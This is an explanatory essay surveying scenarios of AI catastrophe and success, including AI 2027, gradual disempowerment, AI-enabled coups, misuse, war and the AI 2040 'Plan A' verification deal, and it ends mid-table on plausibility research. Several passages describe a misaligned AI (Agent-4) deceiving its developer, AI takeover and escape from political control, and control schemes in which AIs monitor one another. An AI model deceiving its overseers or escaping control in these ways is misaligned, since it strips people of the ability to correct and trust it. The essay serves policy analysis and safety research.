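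Barak describes a more bureaucratic version, in which a government uses AI tax inspectors to pursue its opponents. Human inspectors might resign or leak the orders to a newspaper, but AI inspectors would not. He also notes that lawmakers did not anticipate AI's capacity for surveillance when they wrote the laws that limit a government's power, and that legislatures and courts have been slower than the executive to adopt AI.

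The plan depends on a large gap between what the plotters' AI can do and what everyone else's can. If rival companies, courts and the press have comparable systems, they can detect a plot and resist it. Barak therefore wants oversight bodies to have strong AI. He has little faith in the alternative of training AI to refuse to take part in a power grab. He argues that an AI working on classified material sees too little of the world to recognise a power grab, and that officials will demand models that rarely refuse. He also would not want an AI to leak secrets whenever it disapproved of something. That is a fair objection to AI whistleblowers, but an AI could refuse an obviously illegal order without reporting it to anyone, as a soldier can.

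Barak treats the rise of authoritarian countries as a separate failure. He fears that China could use AI to become the dominant power, and notes that it already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and that its public likes AI more than the American public does. In this scenario, AI may do exactly what its users want, and the Chinese government would consider the outcome a success.

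### Large-scale misuse

Misuse is the simplest failure to describe. AI gives more people the knowledge to do great harm, one of them obtains the means, and the defences fail. How much AI adds to the risk depends on what was stopping such people before.

Cyberattackers mostly need knowledge and effort. But Barak expects AI to help defenders more in the end. Software companies put up with security flaws because finding and fixing them costs money they could spend on new features, and hospitals and town halls can't afford staff to watch their networks day and night. AI makes both fixing flaws and watching networks cheap. He concedes that attackers may adopt new tools sooner, so security could get worse before it improves.

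With chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, attackers also have to obtain materials, make the weapon and deliver it without being caught. Barak thinks lack of knowledge is the largest obstacle to biological attacks, so AI worries him most there. He is also less sure that defenders have the advantage against them. He doesn't believe companies can keep such knowledge out of freely available models forever, but he thinks restrictions on models give society time to improve virus detection, develop vaccines faster and screen DNA orders more strictly.

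Those who predict a catastrophe have to assume that attackers will stay ahead of all these measures. Barak argues that if intelligence depends on computing power, and responsible people have most of it, the defenders should usually win. This is persuasive as long as defenders use the protection available to them, since a better defensive AI doesn't help a town hall that never installs the update.

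Even a terrible attack would probably leave survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in scattered places and varied circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why adaptation fails everywhere. In *AI 2027*, outside evaluators find in July 2027 that a new model could help amateurs design a biological weapon. No attack follows, and by the end of the year people cite the false alarm as a reason to ignore warnings about AI takeover.

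### War between rival states

Critch also describes a "flash war". Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation if it is attacked. Then one system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack. In one version, the system retaliates automatically. In another, officials decide, but they have orders to retaliate and only the false report to rely on, so they retaliate too. More reliable sensors would make such a war less likely, but the deeper cause is that each country answers threats with threats.

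Barak describes how a country might start a war deliberately. Nuclear powers may fear that AI will soon produce defences that make their weapons useless, which would give them a reason to use the weapons while they still work. Or a country may decide that AI and robotics have given it a large lead that will not last, and strike first. In the games of Intelligence Rising, by contrast, the side that had fallen behind attacked.

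The attacker would have to be very confident that it knew how far a rival's secret programme had got, and that almost none of the rival's nuclear weapons would survive. Critch's flash war doesn't depend on such confidence, because nobody chooses it. It can happen only if governments tie total retaliation to a single warning system, which they can decline to do. Critch adds that a war that unfolds slowly gives other people more chances to make peace.

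### Economic and political disruption

Barak guesses that if AGI turns out badly, it will be through a "hot mess". He compares it to the First World War, which no country intended to become a four-year global conflict.

His example begins with job losses that people blame on AI, rightly or wrongly. The public turns against the technology and companies build fewer data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their most profitable customers, and inequality gets worse. Then terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and withholds all new models from the public, so the best AI is used only for the companies' own research and for national security. China begins a secret programme of its own. Each country fears what the other may be hiding, and one of them strikes first.

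Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes this kind of failure more generally. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an open AI takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller, connected disruptions cross critical thresholds over time. Gradual disempowerment is also slow, but it can end in a flourishing economy that people no longer control, whereas in a hot mess society grows fragile and then breaks.

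A hot mess is easier to believe in than any single chain of events, partly because it includes many such chains. Barak calls it a catch-all for "none of the above" and "all of the above". So broad a category is little help to a government in deciding what to prevent. His example also includes half a dozen decisions that somebody could make differently. For instance, the government could restrict only the most dangerous uses, or use the growth from AI to pay for a larger safety net. Barak is unsure whether governments would act in time. They reacted quickly to COVID-19 and slowly to climate change, and he suspects AI may look more like climate change until it is too late.

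### How the chains compare

| Failure | Speed | AI systems | Do people intend harm? | When does it become irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Sudden | One | No | Once the AI has outgrown human control |
| Race ending of *AI 2027* | Months to lose control, then over two years until extinction | A few, which cooperate | No | Before any visible disaster |
| *What failure looks like*, slow version | Years | Many | No | At no identifiable moment |
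| *What failure looks like*, violent version | Years, then sudden | Many | No | In a crisis, when many systems fail together |
| Production web | Years; months in one version | Many | No | Once people depend on the companies to survive |
| Gradual disempowerment | Years or longer | Many | No | Once people have too little economic and political power to reverse it |
| Seizure of power | Fast or slow | One or more, obeying a few people | Yes | Once AI has replaced the people who could refuse orders |
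| Misuse | Usually fast | Any number | Yes | Only if survivors cannot rebuild |
| War | Minutes to years | Several, on opposing sides | Sometimes | Only if survivors cannot rebuild |
| Hot mess | Years | Many | Sometimes | Late, after many chances to intervene |

The speed of a story determines what its author has to explain. In a fast takeover such as Sable's, the hard part is explaining how one system became so capable before anyone could respond. Once the reader accepts that, it doesn't matter much how society is organised. A slow failure doesn't require a sudden jump in capability, but the author has to explain why people went on using systems that kept causing trouble. Christiano and Critch both explain this by competition, so an agreement that reduced competition would weaken their scenarios more than Yudkowsky and Soares's.

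The last column matters for anyone who plans to wait for a warning. An attack or a war is obvious when it happens, and there may still be time to limit the damage. In the race ending and in gradual disempowerment, it is too late to act by the time most people see any harm. A government worried about those two scenarios would have to watch for less obvious signs than disasters, such as how often officials overrule an AI's advice.

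### What researchers thought in 2020

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked specialists which failures they considered most likely. In August 2020, they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. The scenarios were a single hostile superintelligence, the slow version of *What failure looks like*, the violent version, war, and misuse.

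The median answers were almost level across the five scenarios, at 10 to 12.5 percent each, with 20 percent for "other", but individual respondents disagreed widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more, and 64 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or less to each of at least three options. The medians for the three scenarios about misaligned AI add up to 37.5 percent at most, yet the median respondent gave the three together 50 percent. This can happen when many people worry about misalignment but disagree about which scenario is most likely.

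The respondents were not very sure of their answers either. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (complete certainty). About 69 percent had lowered their estimate for the single-superintelligence scenario since entering the field, though they may only have come to think that something else would happen first.

The survey records what a small group of people who already took AI risk seriously enough to work on it believed before ChatGPT existed. Clarke and colleagues also caution that the scenarios overlapped and that the definition was loose enough to include a nuclear war that a well-behaved AGI would have prevented. The high figure for "other" looks reasonable in hindsight, since *Gradual Disempowerment* and *AI-Enabled Coups* both appeared years later. In a larger survey by AI Impacts, the median machine learning researcher gave human-level AI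 a 5 to 10 percent chance of causing extinction, but that figure does not show how the researchers thought it would happen.

### Is AI a normal technology?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question assumptions that most of these stories share. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world. A better model has little effect until somebody builds a useful product with it and other people reorganise their work around that product. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also argue that an AI, however intelligent, gains power only when people give it some, and they expect people to demand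 proof of reliability first.

Cappelen and Goldstein, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for AI catastrophe to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor deny the first premise, even for systems that do extremely well on tests. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly criticizes gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technical progress. CFG has written a future in which progress falters and major incidents remain rare.

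The AI Futures Project replied that an AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for hospitals and factories to adopt them, which is how the race ending begins. That is a good answer for the part of the story set inside OpenBrain. It works less well for what follows, because within about a year Agent-5 also has to become a trusted adviser to the government, enter the armed forces and run a new industrial economy. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect those steps to take decades.

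Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition will make people hand over authority sooner, since a firm that insists on human approval for every decision will lose to one that doesn't. People have been quick to try AI, and Barak puts the number of ChatGPT users at nearly a billion. But asking a chatbot for advice is a much smaller step than letting it run a company, so this figure is weak evidence of how fast people will hand over authority.

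The objection also does not rule out several of the failures, since terrorists and governments that want to spy on their opponents do not need AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves worry about inequality, the loss of trust and the decline of democracy, and they want societies to become more resilient. Their argument is strongest against the takeover and production web scenarios, in which AI has to acquire enormous power within a few years.

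Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay with members of the AI Futures Project to find out where they agreed. Both sides accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until it reached something like AGI, and that an AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not behave like one. They still disagreed about how soon AGI was likely to be developed and deployed.

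## What does a scenario of success have to show?

A scenario of success has to show how every danger is overcome, because one that nobody stops is enough for a scenario of failure. The *Summary* of AI governance research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lists four dangers: AI that pursues its own goals, people who use AI to do great harm, a war between great powers, and a society stuck with harmful values or authoritarian rule. MIRI thinks the default outcome is probably human extinction.

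The AI Futures Project found the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* harder to write, because it had to start with a misaligned Agent-4 and a Chinese rival close behind.

### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who establish that it has been deceiving the company. OpenBrain shuts it down, goes back to an older model and trains successors that reason in readable English, so that people can check their thinking. The president hands OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals, which protects its lead over China during the safety work. In 2028 OpenBrain builds a superintelligence that does what the committee wants. China's superintelligence is misaligned, and the two systems negotiate a settlement between the countries. People survive and become very rich.

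A lot has to go right within a few months. The leak comes in time, a divided committee chooses caution, Agent-4 leaves evidence that researchers can find, and the new training method works. Then a handful of officials and executives have to choose not to use an obedient superintelligence to seize the country. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), compares this ending to a "hail mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football, and thinks it shows only that success is possible in theory.

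The AI Futures Project doesn't recommend the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* either. In later work, it calls a similar course "Plan C", in which the leading company spends part of its lead on safety. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a misaligned takeover as arguably the most likely result of that plan. The AI Futures Project has summed up its prediction in *AI 2027* as either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. By that description, even the hopeful ending avoids the first of MIRI's dangers but not the last, the concentration of power.

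### Plan A, year by year

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments act before anyone has built Agent-4. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan, at the most basic level, an arms control deal. The United States and China regulate advanced AI together, so neither has to worry that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a column for the Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL, recounts the scenario. In 2028, AI is the biggest issue in the American election. In 2029, the president proposes a deal, and China accepts because it fears unrest, job losses, rogue AI and what America might do if it reached superintelligence first.

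Neither country trusts the other, so they begin with crude measures that are easy to check. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. All new training stops, but existing models keep running in data centres fitted with devices that confirm nobody is training a new one. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power.

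Even 1 percent of the world's computing power would be about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the fictional OpenBrain owned in late 2025. This is based on Hamamoto's figure of about 2,800 H100-equivalents for 0.001 percent. In the story, though, much of this computing power is scattered among smugglers' customers, and half of the untraced chips later turn up in satellite images.

Research resumes in 2030 under four principles. The first is to slow down whenever safety requires it. The second is to make almost all AI research public, so that rivals and auditors can see how companies train each model and raise the alarm, while keeping customers' use of AI private. The third is to spread AI widely, which public research supports by letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The fourth is to keep progress reversible by relying more on additional chips than on better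 algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm.

The two countries then raise the permitted level of capability together. They pause in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, and spend the next five years making alignment a science. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that safety in this period depends mainly on control. The systems work in guarded data centres, and AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. He doesn't think these measures would contain a superintelligence, which is why the countries pause at expert level. In 2040 the governments give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and development towards superintelligence begins.

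The story also allows for the deal to collapse. The two countries build their new data centres where the rival could most easily reach them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal failed, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy the centres before they could be taken. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. The authors call this "mutually assured compute destruction".

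In the scenario, the economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032 alone. Machines do 20 percent of all work by value that year and 85 percent by 2035. American adults receive a "citizen's dividend", funded by fees on computing power and robots, which starts at $45,000 a year and reaches about $1 million by 2035. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8 percent of Americans are still in paid work by the mid-2030s.

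### Which parts are predictions?

Alexander's stated rule for the story is that the American government makes only good decisions and everybody else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when they have reason to. The president's offer to China is therefore a recommendation, while China's acceptance, the amount of hidden computing power and the rate of growth are predictions of what would follow.

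The authors don't always follow this rule. In the scenario, people outside the United States receive an average dividend of only $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The authors don't consider this fair and call it "a concession to political reality". They were predicting what American voters would accept, not recommending what America should do. Mowshowitz reports that they would also prefer a slower handover to AI than the one they wrote. Alexander says superintelligence follows the handover so soon only for the sake of the narrative, and that he would give the AIs until 2100 if they wanted that long to be sure.

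Richard Ngo, who helped to improve the drafts, complained that readers can't tell which parts of the scenario are goals and which are included for realism. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, replied that a supplement separates the two. That helps a careful reader, but many people will read only the story or a summary of it, and may attack a choice nobody recommends.

### The other plans

In 2029 the story can branch five ways. Under Plan B, the United States merges its leading AI projects under the president, sabotages China's projects and uses the extra lead to work on safety. By 2031 the president has to choose between handing power to AI and escalating towards war. Under Plan C, there is no deal because China insists on verifying American compliance and the United States won't admit Chinese inspectors. The leading company pauses briefly and then continues, using a fifth of its computing power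 for safety. A variant, C+, adds domestic regulation. Under Plan D, everyone races, and AI goes from automating coding in early 2030 to superintelligence in early 2031.

Hamamoto reproduces the authors' estimates. The time and outcome figures are median estimates from Eli Lifland, one of the authors, and assume that somebody starts attempting the plan in early 2029. The last column gives the range across five authors.

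| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: spend the lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
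| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Avoiding takeover is much easier than reaching a great future. Under Plan A, Lifland gives a 30 percent chance that people avoid a misaligned takeover but fall short of a great future. All five authors consider Plan D the most likely course.

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, and the wide differences between his colleagues' estimates support his caution. If the leading company does no more than use up its lead, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a misaligned takeover at about 70 percent, while Ryan Greenblatt puts it at 20 percent. Estimates also change over time. Greenblatt (2025), which used the same letters for an earlier set of plans, put the takeover risk under Plan A at 7 percent. *AI 2040* gives estimates that imply a risk of between 19 and 30 percent for its Plan A, although the two plans are not identical.

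The table leaves out Plan S, an indefinite halt. In the paper's version, governments ban research into better algorithms, and AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning. The paper says Plan S might be better than Plan A and simpler for regulators to carry out, but rejects it because the halt would probably collapse within a decade or so. By then, with no advanced AI to study, researchers would have learned less about alignment. Anyone who thinks a treaty could last fifty years should probably prefer Plan S.

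### Testing a plan by writing it out

In scenario scrutiny, the writer of a success story asks at each step what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. According to the AI Futures Project's essay on the method, several familiar proposals fail this test.

People who call for "democratic, multinational development of AGI" may be unable to say what that would look like. Those who want to retrain displaced workers, as governments did after earlier waves of automation, have to name jobs that people would still do better than AGI. Those who want to beat China to AGI have to say what America would do after winning, because the goal of getting there first doesn't settle that. If China needed another year to catch up, Washington could attack Chinese data centres, bargain, or enjoy the growth until its lead ran out.

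Other proposals are workable but miss the main problem. If Congress made AI companies liable for the harm they cause, and the events of *AI 2027* followed, liability might prevent some risky products. But it wouldn't help OpenBrain decide whether to keep using Agent-4 with a Chinese rival two months behind. The essay accepts that such a law could still be worth having as part of a larger package. The law's supporters should describe a future in which it makes a difference, and ask how much they had to distort the story for that to happen.

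The test also revealed a mistake in Plan A. Its authors wanted the United States and China to pause before either had a superhuman coder. A robust agreement would need technology to verify what was happening inside data centres, but much of that technology didn't exist. So they added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it, called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the American COVID-19 vaccine programme. They also changed their advice on what governments should do now. This is better evidence for the method than its success against other people's slogans, because the authors had reason to want their own plan to work.

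The technology is still missing. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers who are trying to build it. On 1 December, David (in Somerville) (2026) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools were not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The tools would allow the centres to reopen. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, study the related problem of how to check what share of its computing power a company uses to make AI more capable. They conclude that the companies' own logs are too easy to manipulate, but that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat.

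Time may be a bigger problem than the engineering. Plan A assumes that without intervention AI would automate AI research in 2030, which leaves room for a deal in 2029. But in November the same group forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If so, the deal in the story comes two years too late. Moving it earlier would reopen the gap that Plan A had closed, because Alexander says the verification technology needs another one or two years. A pause could still begin with inspectors and idle data centres, but it would require greater sacrifices than in the story.

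The AI Futures Project admits that scenario scrutiny has drawbacks. A scenario takes much longer to read than a list of principles. It has to choose one path, because nobody can write a story in which the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability". Readers can't see which details matter, so they may waste time debating ones that don't. Writers can also become more confident without noticing that they have glossed over the parts they don't understand, or grow too attached to one future. The group tries to limit these problems with footnotes, supplements and outside reviewers.

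### Would the deal happen, and would it last?

Plan A exempts the American government from the equilibrium test. This is reasonable for the government's first decision, because a recommendation has to assume that somebody follows it. But the United States also has to keep making good decisions until 2040, through the elections of 2032 and 2036, despite pressure from industry and voters to do something else.

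A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post made a related objection. The story assumes that by 2028 politicians will see AI as a race to superintelligence, inseparable from relations with China, but most of them treat AI and China as separate subjects. If voters were frightened of AI and disliked the companies, a candidate could make the simpler promise of taking over the companies. The United States has the legal means to do so, and it has taken drastic action against an industry before, when it banned alcohol. The objection suggests that a government alarmed enough to adopt Plan A might well do something else, though it doesn't show that the plan is a bad idea.

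China's agreement to the plan is a prediction, so critics can dispute it directly. Astral Codex Ten argues that China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Yishan, a critic whom Mowshowitz discusses, thinks China would accept equality with America but not a deal that made American superiority permanent. The plan is only partly a tie, because both countries may build equally capable AI, but the United States gets 35 percent of the world's computing power and robots, China 20 percent and everybody else 45 percent. Mowshowitz concedes that if Yishan is right, there may be no deal that both countries would sign. But he argues that many agreements looked impossible until the parties had enough reason to make them, and that both countries would have a great deal to gain from this one.

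Alexander considers a collapse of the deal the biggest risk of going too slowly. The nuclear arms treaties START and New START lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. In the comments on Mowshowitz's essay, a member of the Plan A team estimated a chance of about 50 percent that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade by 2040, but only a 10 percent chance that a secret project would reach expert-level AI undetected by then.

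The low figure for secret projects depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of open questions that he published the day after the launch, estimates that with a tenth of the computing power an intelligence explosion would take 6 times as long, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. The team member expected a secret project to have about a thirtieth of what the leading companies had before the deal. If the slowdown follows a power law, the takeoff would take

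30^(log₁₀ 6) ≈ 14 times as long.

Plan D's one-year takeoff would then last about 14 years, and a project that began it in 2030 would finish after 2040. Across Larsen's range, the takeoff would last from 6 to 22 years. If it lasted only six, the cheating project would finish before the cautious countries did. Larsen says that his colleagues had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

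Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, worries about what he calls "dry tinder". Plan A lets the world build a huge stock of chips while forbidding their use for the most dangerous research. If the deal collapsed, companies could quickly switch all of those chips to that research, and the race would be faster than if there had been no deal. Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to prevent this. In the story, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, about 200 times as many as in 2029, so nearly all of them are new and the rule could cover most of them. It would work only if both governments put their most valuable machinery within a rival's reach and left it there. In response to the criticism, Larsen suggests another version of the plan that would limit the number of chips instead.

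### Objections to delay itself

Some critics oppose any slowdown in AI. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that delay would hold up useful inventions for no reason and weaken the best means of dealing with other problems, such as falling fertility. Another commenter replied that even without a takeover, AI could concentrate power or gradually disempower people. Alexander answers that Plan A is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. He says it could lead to a cure for cancer by 2035, which is sooner than many enthusiasts for rapid progress expect.

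That answer relies on the growth figures, which James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubts. He says 50 percent growth would be extraordinary for a rich economy over five years, let alone in one. The journalist Shakeel Hashim thinks slower growth would hardly change the recommendations. It would leave the safety measures intact, but Alexander's case for the plan is that AI creates a surplus large enough to satisfy everybody, and a smaller surplus would lead to less agreement. Alexander accepts that if AI produces only a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything".

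Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether superintelligence is near. Mowshowitz, who thinks it is, agrees that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Vitalik Buterin also thinks the main disagreement is about future capability. He favours defensive technologies that would be useful either way, though Mowshowitz says Buterin realises they would not be enough against a superintelligence.

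Ramez Naam and Séb Krier are more afraid of the governments that would enforce the delay. Naam compares controls on computing power to the practices of authoritarian states, and Krier warns that governments would gain power in the name of transparency. Plan A answered Krier that it doesn't propose to nationalise companies, that it wants to spread power among more of them, and that Washington already has strong powers over AI firms, and public research would make those powers easier to see. This answers the fear of a secret government project better than the fear of inspectors, since tracking nearly every advanced chip in the world would need many inspectors.

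Mitchell Porter makes the opposite complaint, that the delay couldn't work. He doesn't believe that millions of AIs could equal the best human experts for years without somebody producing a superintelligence. The team replied that legal research would be public and secret research would have too few chips. Porter answered that he was worried about the AIs themselves, which he expects to escape political control however good the regulation is. The team's reply doesn't settle whether they would. The team is confident because the data centres would be guarded, but its members still put the risk of misaligned takeover at 19 percent or more.

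### Success without a global deal

The British government's Augmented Growth scenario for 2030 succeeds without a global treaty, relying mainly on safety standards that allied countries share. This is enough because AI in the scenario stays well short of superintelligence, so nobody has to control a system smarter than its makers. The scenario is easier to believe if AI progress slows, but it gives little guidance otherwise.

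Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, assumes much more capable AI in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. As the AI Futures Project summarises it, AI systems soon resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Alexander uses the same phrase for the AIs of the late 2030s in Plan A, where they are held at that level until researchers have solved alignment. Amodei instead describes what such AIs could do for health, poverty and government if all goes well. His essay gives a good account of the value of success but leaves out most of the steps needed to reach it. By September 2026 Amodei was also calling for a slower pace, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

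Masayoshi Son of SoftBank describes a more commercial kind of success, in which AI accounts for about 20 percent of the world economy by 2040. The Centre for Future Generations describes good endings both for a world where AI progress levels off and for one where it takes off. These scenarios describe different kinds of success. A future with cheap, useful tools and one in which superintelligence helps to settle the galaxy both count, but a policy that leads to one may prevent the other.

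In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved towards a domestic approach, suggesting that the United States might regulate its own companies first and seek an international agreement later. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that the leading companies use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and that he proposed cutting this to about 10 percent. Larsen estimates, again assuming a power law, that a fivefold cut would make takeoff about three and a half times slower. China could use that time to catch up, but the group argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have fewer American models to learn from and fewer algorithms to steal.

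### Why one success story is not enough

If nobody can write a plausible story in which a plan works, either its supporters don't know what the steps are or somebody has a reason to wreck it. The AI Futures Project calls the lack of such a story "a big red flag". It compares a scenario to the blueprint and cost estimates that a builder submits with a bid. A client should refuse a bid without them, but doesn't have to accept a bid just because it includes them.

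Krier prefers muddling through to planning. Mowshowitz thinks that is a poor strategy, and that people who muddle through still need to know their next options. A plan for the whole transition to superintelligence needs a complete scenario of success, although a single law does not.

A plausible story may still be unlikely. The authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and Lifland gives it a 42 percent chance of leading to a great future if it does. Together, these estimates imply about a 1 to 6 percent chance of success through Plan A. These low odds don't justify rejecting the plan, because adopting it is a choice and the authors are trying to make it more likely. They are still a reason to ask what the plan would achieve in other futures, including those where China refuses or AI progress stalls.

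The story also can't show that Plan A is the best plan, because its rivals haven't been tested in the same way. Larsen says that nobody has publicly worked out another proposal in nearly as much depth. He would like to see full scenarios for an indefinite halt, limits on each country's stock of chips, and a single international project to develop AI. Until those exist, readers will know more about Plan A's difficulties than about those of its rivals.

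Governments may also carry out only half of a plan. One worry about Plan B is that leaders would keep the sabotage and drop the slowdown, which would be worse than an ordinary race. Similarly, under Plan A, a government might welcome the growth, the robots and the new data centres but refuse to build any of them in Mongolia.

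## What makes a scenario credible?

Supporters and critics of Plan A disagree about whether its story is plausible, and they can't wait until 2040 to find out, so they need tests they can apply today. *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 15 studies in which plausibility was the most common test, followed by consistency, relevance, novelty, completeness, transparency and importance. Steinmann (2024) points out that scenarios help with a decision only if they are fit for that purpose, so how much each test matters depends on the reader.

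### Six criteria

Plausibility, whether a future could happen given what people know now, is the hardest criterion to apply. The other five are easier to define.

Internal consistency means that no part of a scenario contradicts another. If governments close the chip factories in 2028 and computing power still doubles in 2029, the writer has to explain where the chips came from. CFG and the British office checked combinations of outcomes for such conflicts before anyone wrote a story. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, calls consistency a substitute for testing a scenario against the facts, which nobody can do in advance. Consistency is necessary for plausibility but doesn't guarantee it, since even a story in which superintelligence emerges from a pocket calculator could be free of contradictions.

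A story can also be internally consistent but conflict with current knowledge, or with the calculations published beside it. *AI 2027* conflicts with its supplements in a few places. Kosow reports an objection to the consistency criterion itself, which is that contradictions in a society often show where it is about to change. A writer who removes them all may remove the cause of the next upheaval. A scenario that includes hypocrisy, like that of the companies in Intelligence Rising, can still be consistent, because people do behave that way.

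A complete scenario states what drives events, what results from them, what the writer has assumed and what the reader needs to know about the background. A scenario is relevant if it bears on the reader's decision. A labour ministry could find CFG's scenarios entirely believable and still have little use for them.

Traceability means that a reader can follow how the writers got from their assumptions to the finished story. Kosow describes it as a substitute for taking part in the scenario workshop. People who were not there can make an informed choice about using the scenarios only if the writers disclose their guesses, disagreements and weak points. Using numbers does not guarantee traceability, because a simulation can contain hundreds of assumptions that its builders never wrote down. The *AI 2027* team published its timelines model, which allowed critics to find errors in it. Traceability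 therefore sometimes makes a scenario look worse than one whose writers kept their workings private.

The last criterion is that a scenario should differ from the others in its set. Crawford and Wright (2022), in *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, recommend more than two scenarios, partly because a pair tends to become one good future and one bad one. The two endings of *AI 2027* are close to that pattern. Difference can conflict with plausibility, because the easiest way to make a set more varied is to add a future that nobody believes in.

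### How much evidence does plausibility need?

*Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, 2013) defines a sufficiently plausible scenario as one with enough evidence for people to consider it "occurrable", and illustrates the idea with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. The definition usefully bases plausibility on evidence instead of taste, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

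Keeler, one of the co-authors, later used the same idea in a survey of people who manage central Arizona's water. Plausible statements about the future ranged from those that merely broke no physical law to those that extended a current trend. That range includes both the spread of AI to more offices, which extends a current trend, and a superintelligence that disempowers humanity, which breaks no physical law that anyone has pointed to. A writer who calls a scenario plausible should therefore also say what kind of evidence supports it.

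Writers can also make a doubtful event look plausible by first assuming something more doubtful. A cure for most cancers by 2035, for example, seems reasonable in a story that already has a loyal superintelligence. But the story shows only that the cure is plausible if the superintelligence is, and evidence for the cure is not evidence for the superintelligence.

Urueña (2019), in *Understanding “plausibility”*, finds no agreement on what plausibility means or how to apply it, and distinguishes two uses. Planners can use it to reject some futures and so limit the set of scenarios they consider. It can also help people think about futures they would otherwise ignore. These uses conflict when a group rejects an unfamiliar future before anyone has explored it.

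### Why planners separated plausibility from probability

Shell's planners avoided probabilities because nobody can list every possible outcome. Derbyshire and colleagues give another reason. Probabilities rest on past events and present knowledge, and both may lead planners to underestimate how extreme the future could be. People asked for probable futures will mostly describe more of what they have already seen. Plausibility was supposed to allow a wider range, including every probable future and some that are not probable.

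In practice, people may not distinguish plausible futures from probable ones, though the distinction makes sense in theory. Derbyshire and colleagues review research suggesting that people judge a story's plausibility by comparing it with what they already know. Participants in scenario workshops explicitly refer to past events. People also treat the plausibility of the stories that come to mind as a clue to how likely an event is. If so, asking for plausible futures will produce much the same answers as asking for probable ones.

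Derbyshire and colleagues tested this in their simulated exercise, held online with 264 native English speakers who had at least an undergraduate degree. Each person saw diagrams of causes and effects for COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom, along with the current figures of 2,989 deaths in August 2021 and a median price of £264,244. Depending on their group, they then gave a "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" high and low figure for a date six months or a year ahead. Some diagrams were simple and others complex, but this made no significant difference to the spread of people's high and low figures. The table averages the results for both kinds.

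| Word in the question | House price, low to high | Monthly deaths, low to high |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | £232,000 to £307,000 | 1,500 to 6,600 |
| Plausible | £222,000 to £313,000 | 1,500 to 8,900 |
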